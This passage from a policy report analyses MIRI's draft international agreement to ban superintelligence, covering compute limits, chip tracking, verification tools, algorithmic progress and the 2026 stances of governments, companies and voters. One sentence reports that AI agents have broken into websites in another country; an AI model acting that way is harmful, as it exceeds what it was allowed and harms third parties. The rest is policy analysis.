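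The limit on further training is easier to break. On the faster assumptions, sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. But the largest open-weight models would be awkward to retrain this way. Kimi K3, for example, is too big for the combined 1.28 terabytes of memory on sixteen H100s.

An appendix sets out how quickly governments should find clusters of each size, starting with the largest:

| Chips (H100s) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Governments should have found them by |
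|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, the substations and the heat. Inspectors might still have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check for hidden chips. Sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Governments would depend on sales records, interviews, informers and undercover operations to find clusters that small.

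The plan is inconsistent about the deadline for small clusters. The fifth article gives each country 120 days to find and gather all of its clusters above 16 chips, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. The two-year deadline seems more realistic.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the coalition generally could not buy the chips, which would give them a reason to join.

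Existing stocks of chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these stayed hidden in one place, their owner could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in twelve days. That violation would not be very dangerous in itself, since dozens of existing models used more computing. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to match a run of 10^26 FLOP. The low limit therefore gives inspectors some time between the first violation and a model at today's frontier, but a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would cut that time to about twelve days.

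Chips outside data centres also make a ban harder to check and enforce. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best graphics cards for home computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement might have to cover these cards too, or require manufacturers to limit their capabilities.

### Checking what the chips are doing

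Declared sites could still run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. This would work because many chips training a model together must exchange far more data than when they run it, at least with the methods of 2025. The idea needs more testing, and MIRI published a project investigating it in July 2026.

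Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into checking that declared work followed the rules and that nobody did any undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips, which can record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
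- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protection for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies.

The last three need no new technology and could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff. The technical methods could eventually give stronger evidence. For now, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them.

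The agreement's low limit makes violations harder to detect with sensors. At 40% use, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a forbidden run of 10^24 would be a tenth of their work. For 100,000 chips it would be a hundredth. Power meters would have to be very accurate to show that a large data centre had done only its declared work. Baker and colleagues also limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but even 1,000 chips can break the 10^24 limit in under two weeks, so their methods suit a higher limit better.

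Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites and that armies would use AI for secret work. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

Their main proposal tries to let a state prove what its computers did without revealing any secrets. It uses cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from data. A change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The check would go roughly like this:

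1. While a data centre works, its hardware produces commitments for the code and data it uses, and the other side receives them.
2. Later, the owner sends the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre recomputes the commitments. If they match, the owner has supplied the real data.
4. The centre runs the other side's tests on the data and releases only the results.

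The tests can stay secret too, so that a state can't prepare a model to pass them. But the commitments cover only the computing that the hardware records, so inspectors still have to check the building for other chips or connections.

Such checks could use new features in the chips or separate devices attached to the network. New chip features would take years to design and spread, and rivals would find it hard to confirm that a finished chip contained nothing hidden. Harack and colleagues think companies could produce separate devices in as little as several months.

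### The tools that exist now

The most mature technical tool is confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent AI chips that keeps data secret while a computer works on it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit, inspected shared code and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because it was not built to withstand an attack by a country such as the United States or China.

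Other tools are still designs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could fit quickly to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a network device that works without a processor trusted by both sides, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware methods by function and feasibility, and complains that engineers have hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

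Governments could start now by tracking sales, inspecting large buildings, interviewing staff and watching from satellites. They could also switch chips off, which is the agreement's fallback when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. After five years, the gain would be 243-fold, so a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is frontier scale.

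The rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a single capability scale and compared their positions with their training compute and release dates. For frontier models, its central estimate was about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold.

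| Yearly improvement | Value of a 10^24 run after five years, in today's FLOP | Time until it matches 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 8 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 6 × 10^28 | 2.1 years |

In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match earlier models might be falling sixtyfold each year. At that rate, after about thirteen months a model trained within the limit could match one trained today with 10^26 operations.

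*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, found that algorithmic gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year, but for runs of 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. Those runs are a hundred million times smaller than the agreement's limit, so the lower figure cannot be applied directly to runs near the limit. But if some improvements help only in very large runs, a halt on such runs would make those improvements less useful.

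The same research found that 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the switch to the transformer. Regulators can lower a limit each year to match steady progress, but they may get no warning of a jump like this.

To lower the limits enough to offset a 243-fold improvement, the coalition would have to cut the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the rule would then cover most homes that have a computer. Scher and colleagues do not want this and doubt that it would be possible.

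A training limit also does not cover the computing a model uses after training. Many models give better answers when they have more computing to think with. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rapid growth in computing use after training could derail regulation based on training compute.

### Watching researchers

Because better algorithms would undermine the limits, the agreement restricts research as well. The restrictions cover:

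- more capable or more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI
- ways of training a model across scattered sites
- forms of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

The Technical Body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody would be allowed to fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as discovering new medicines, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

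Research is harder to monitor than chip purchases, which are large and leave records, because ideas can spread in conversation. Scher and colleagues respond that few researchers would need monitoring. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. The coalition could interview these researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor where former researchers live and work. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

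This might catch a large project, but Scher and colleagues concede that a new form of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The measures would also intrude heavily on people who had broken no law, and in the United States a ban on publishing would probably face a free speech challenge under the Constitution.

Developments since 2025 have weakened the argument that only a few people matter. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could contribute much to building a superintelligence. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts on the TasteVal tasks. The agreement would allow a data centre to keep running such a model, which could then do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues had warned in the draft that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would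 have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, which companies and armies would be very reluctant to show them.

### Inspections that either power could block

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country would accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The Executive Council would also need consensus to rule that a member had broken the agreement.

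This looks like the most serious flaw in the design, because these two countries are the most likely to build a superintelligence. The draft partly makes up for it, since both countries would have permanent inspectors at declared sites, receive all of the Technical Body's information and run their own intelligence operations. They would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. However, these measures would not give inspectors access to undeclared buildings.

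Military sites raise a similar difficulty. The agreement allows less physical access to sensitive facilities, which is probably necessary for any army to accept it, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose such a facility. Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before an army moved them to a secret location. That could help with declared military chips, but intelligence agencies would still have to find undeclared ones.

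### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found against it, the country might face sanctions, more monitoring or the loss of chips. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets and refuse visas.

As a last resort, the agreement permits cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A member could act on credible evidence without asking the Council first. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a ruling against themselves.

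Other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Neither of the two leading powers seems likely to keep this promise if the other bombs one of its data centres, and both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. That may be true for smaller countries. Between the leading powers, a threat to restart their own programmes would probably be more credible, but carrying it out would end the ban.

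Countries that never joined the ban would have trouble catching up. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter those countries' AI projects. This seems right as long as training needs many advanced chips, but it would be much less likely to hold if better algorithms removed that need.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that had decided to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would make leaving much harder, but each side would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

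### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously. The agreement's fifteen articles include neither these conditions nor an end date. The Council can amend the agreement only by consensus, so either leading power could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume development, although the other could then leave the agreement.

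ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan from 2024, would instead prevent superintelligence for twenty years while countries built new institutions, including an international body to oversee AI and a joint laboratory for advanced research. A fixed period is easier to explain to voters, and a joint laboratory gives countries something in return for stopping their own projects. But twenty years might be too short or too long for the safety research, and the laboratory would concentrate the knowledge that the ban was meant to contain.

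MIRI's earlier draft treaty gave more power to a central international authority, which would have done much of the checking. The November 2025 version leaves most of the checking to the leading states. These states already have intelligence agencies and would trust their own findings more than an outside body's, but smaller members would have to rely on the findings of two governments that might both prefer to ignore a violation.

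### The cost of delay

Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they did not expect that and proposed reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would jointly test verification methods and negotiate the limits.

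Each year spent on these stages would weaken the final agreement. There would be more chips to find, and governments that understood the value of superintelligence might start building secret sites. The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, so a later start would also leave more capable models in use.

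Harack and colleagues estimate that the technical tools could take up to five years to be ready. Governments could sign a ban before then and switch off every chip whose use inspectors could not verify. With today's tools, that might be a large share of the world's AI chips, and many of the services that run on them would stop.

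## Where governments and companies stand on a ban

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would have to found the coalition together. By 5 December 2026, neither government had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and American officials had spoken against even a pause. Many other governments wanted to act on advanced AI, but they mostly asked for rules such as safety tests, accident reports and standards for developers. A company can follow such rules and still build a superintelligence, which a ban would forbid however careful the company was.

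### The White House's new name for AI

This difference became harder to follow on 22 September, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. The new term covers all AI, including existing chatbots. The government's AI standards body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

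"We will only encourage super intelligence," Trump said in the same speech. He was using the term to mean AI, but in the sense Sanders and Casar use, this would be a promise to help companies build what their bill forbids. Common Dreams thought he was plainly unaware that the term already had a meaning. Casar responded as if Trump had used it in the narrow sense, saying that experts feared superintelligence could kill countless people "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

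The confusion can also make Trump sound more cautious than he is. Before he met Xi Jinping on 24 September, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Someone who knew only the technical meaning might read this as a call to freeze development, but two days later he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

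A law or treaty can avoid the problem by defining its terms, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but headlines and speeches rarely define them. An opponent of the bill could now use the government's own term and tell voters that the bill would ban "super intelligence", and many voters would think of the assistant on their phone.

### The United States

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance, according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please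 control the AI technology we created* (2026). An international ban would require both a pause and new global governance.

Trump had already called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" on 14 September, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration has also relied on promises from the companies. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that the major developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. The accord sets some rules, but a company can presumably withdraw from it.

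His main reason for refusing to slow down is the US lead over China, which he said was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Estimates based on comparisons of published models range from two to ten months. A shorter lead makes stopping alone riskier, but the United States would also give up less by stopping together with China.

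In Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors unveiled it, because Republicans controlled both chambers and had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won back the House and Senate in November. Republicans suffered losses in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The bill will still lapse if it has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Trump can veto whatever passes until he leaves office in January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

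Not all Democrats want a ban either. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that two possible presidential candidates pursued regulation rather than a ban in September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further in November and called for a pause and a ban, adding that "it can't wait until 2027".

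A federal ban before 2029 looks very unlikely unless Trump changes his mind. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles much technology law, told a conference in September that even a bipartisan bill on guardrails might not come until 2027, MeriTalk reported. A law on testing, or perhaps Casar's narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, has a better chance of passing than a ban.

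### China

China's leaders talk about keeping control of AI more readily than Trump does, but they haven't proposed to stop developing it. In July Xi said no single country should dominate the technology, and urged international cooperation. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and asked countries to promote open-source models. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

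Taken literally, Xi's principle would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence that people could not control. But he described no test, limit or inspection to put it into practice. The principle is also hard to reconcile with Fu's request, because a government that promotes open-weight models gives up one of the main ways to control those models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made two agreements on AI at their September summit in Washington. They set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel to notify each other of incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither agreement limits what either country may develop. Trump said afterwards that China wanted to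 stop American progress and that he was "not looking to open it up".

The channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents have shown that this can happen. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on events that cause physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

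MIRI's staged plan would have the two countries notify each other of large training runs, whereas the incident channel gives notice only after something has gone wrong. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails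 would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this. The agreement is about who decides to fire a weapon, so a laboratory could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

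Trump's tone changed between September, when he rejected guardrails altogether, and November, when he announced some. But at the press conference where he announced them, he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A president who thinks the winner takes everything may well agree to rules against accidents, but he is much less likely to agree that nobody should win. The United States is also using export controls, which slow one side down, whereas a ban would have to stop both. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

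The next chance was the G20 summit, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would be there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### The United Nations

Two days before the Security Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders wanted companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

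They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when an AI system crossed an agreed threshold of ability. This is the part of the statement closest to a ban, because governments meeting about a dangerous system could decide to stop it. But the statement is not binding, and the leaders left the thresholds and what would happen after a meeting for later negotiation.

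The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Britain and France both argued for controls that same week, so not signing does not always mean opposition.

France convened the Security Council session of 23 September, where Altman told the ministers that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity. They asked for milder measures than these warnings might suggest. Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control.

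Only the agreement on biological weapons would prohibit anything, and it would prohibit a use of AI rather than its development, so a company could satisfy all of these requests and still train a superintelligence.

Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the two men "because they are right", and hoped for a single set of global standards. The day before, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a shared framework for managing AI risks. He also wanted the United States and China to talk as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Guterres cannot force them to talk. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

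Anthony Aguirre, in a *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. The Institute had reason to be disappointed, because it had organised the October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It has four parts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*:

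- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

None of these is a ban, and Burnham did not ask for one. He stressed that his message was "not all doom".

His evidence seems to support something stricter. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Institute was highly uncertain, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. If people must always keep control, and nobody can show that they would, then developers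 should not build those systems yet. The compact would amount to a temporary ban if governments required developers to show this before building them. If governments only required companies to publish their risks and admit inspectors, development could continue without that evidence.

The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. He promised that the Institute would publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. Sobel's separate bill in the British Parliament would ban superintelligence outright.

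### What company leaders asked for

Amodei called in September for developers to pace their advances, and Altman and Musk backed him. Pacing means going more slowly, perhaps with time for testing between models, but it doesn't rule out building superintelligence. ABC News pointed out that both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within about a week of the call.

Calls for standards are separate from calls for a ban. On 21 September OpenAI urged the United States to lead a worldwide effort to write AI standards, arguing that a fragmented system would otherwise develop around the country, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. The argument was shrewd because it appealed to the president's wish for American leadership. Worldwide standards would also suit a company that would rather follow one set of rules than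 dozens. In November Amodei published a second essay on pacing, with principles for a law that would include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the speed of development.

| Who | Slow down | Common standards | Ban superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Did not ask for it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Did not ask for it |
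| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Proposed regular safety calls between companies | Doubted that anyone should press a stop button |
| Two employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes, through the bill | Yes, through the bill | Yes |

The two employees are Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself. Both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill by name, as did several other people at AI companies. Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

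Many more insiders have given warnings without endorsing a ban. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to leave the "default path". Ansari cited his essay in support of a ban, but the ban was her own conclusion.

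Chief executives have reason to ask for standards rather than a ban, since standards might protect their companies from less careful competitors. Their employees also have money at stake, which makes employees' endorsements of a ban more telling, but a handful of signatures doesn't show what most people at these companies think.

### What the polls asked

Americans are worried about AI, but whether a majority wants to stop it depends on what pollsters ask. The table paraphrases questions from four September 2026 polls.

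| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
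| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Which of four options on the pace of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The Politico result appears in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the last in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Quinnipiac question is the most informative because it let people choose between stopping and slowing down. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. Quinnipiac's condition was easier to meet, since it required only that somebody could evaluate safety, yet less than half as many people chose to stop.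 Opinion may have changed in a year, but more likely, many people who accept a pause when it is the only cautious option would prefer to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Poll results also depend on how much room people have to express doubt. In the Politico poll, 22% said they didn't know. In the Data for Progress poll, only 7% gave neither answer, perhaps partly because the question described a definite proposal. That proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% doesn't measure support for the ban alone. A separate study comes closer to measuring that. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though some of them might not mind if a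 government built it.

Rules are more popular than any kind of halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A ban still has support in both parties. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans backed the Sanders–Casar proposal.

The public also seems less concerned about the race with China than Trump is. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, and people who rate control highly might still oppose a ban if they were told that China would continue development. Pollsters testing this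 would need to define superintelligence, because the government now uses the word for every chatbot.
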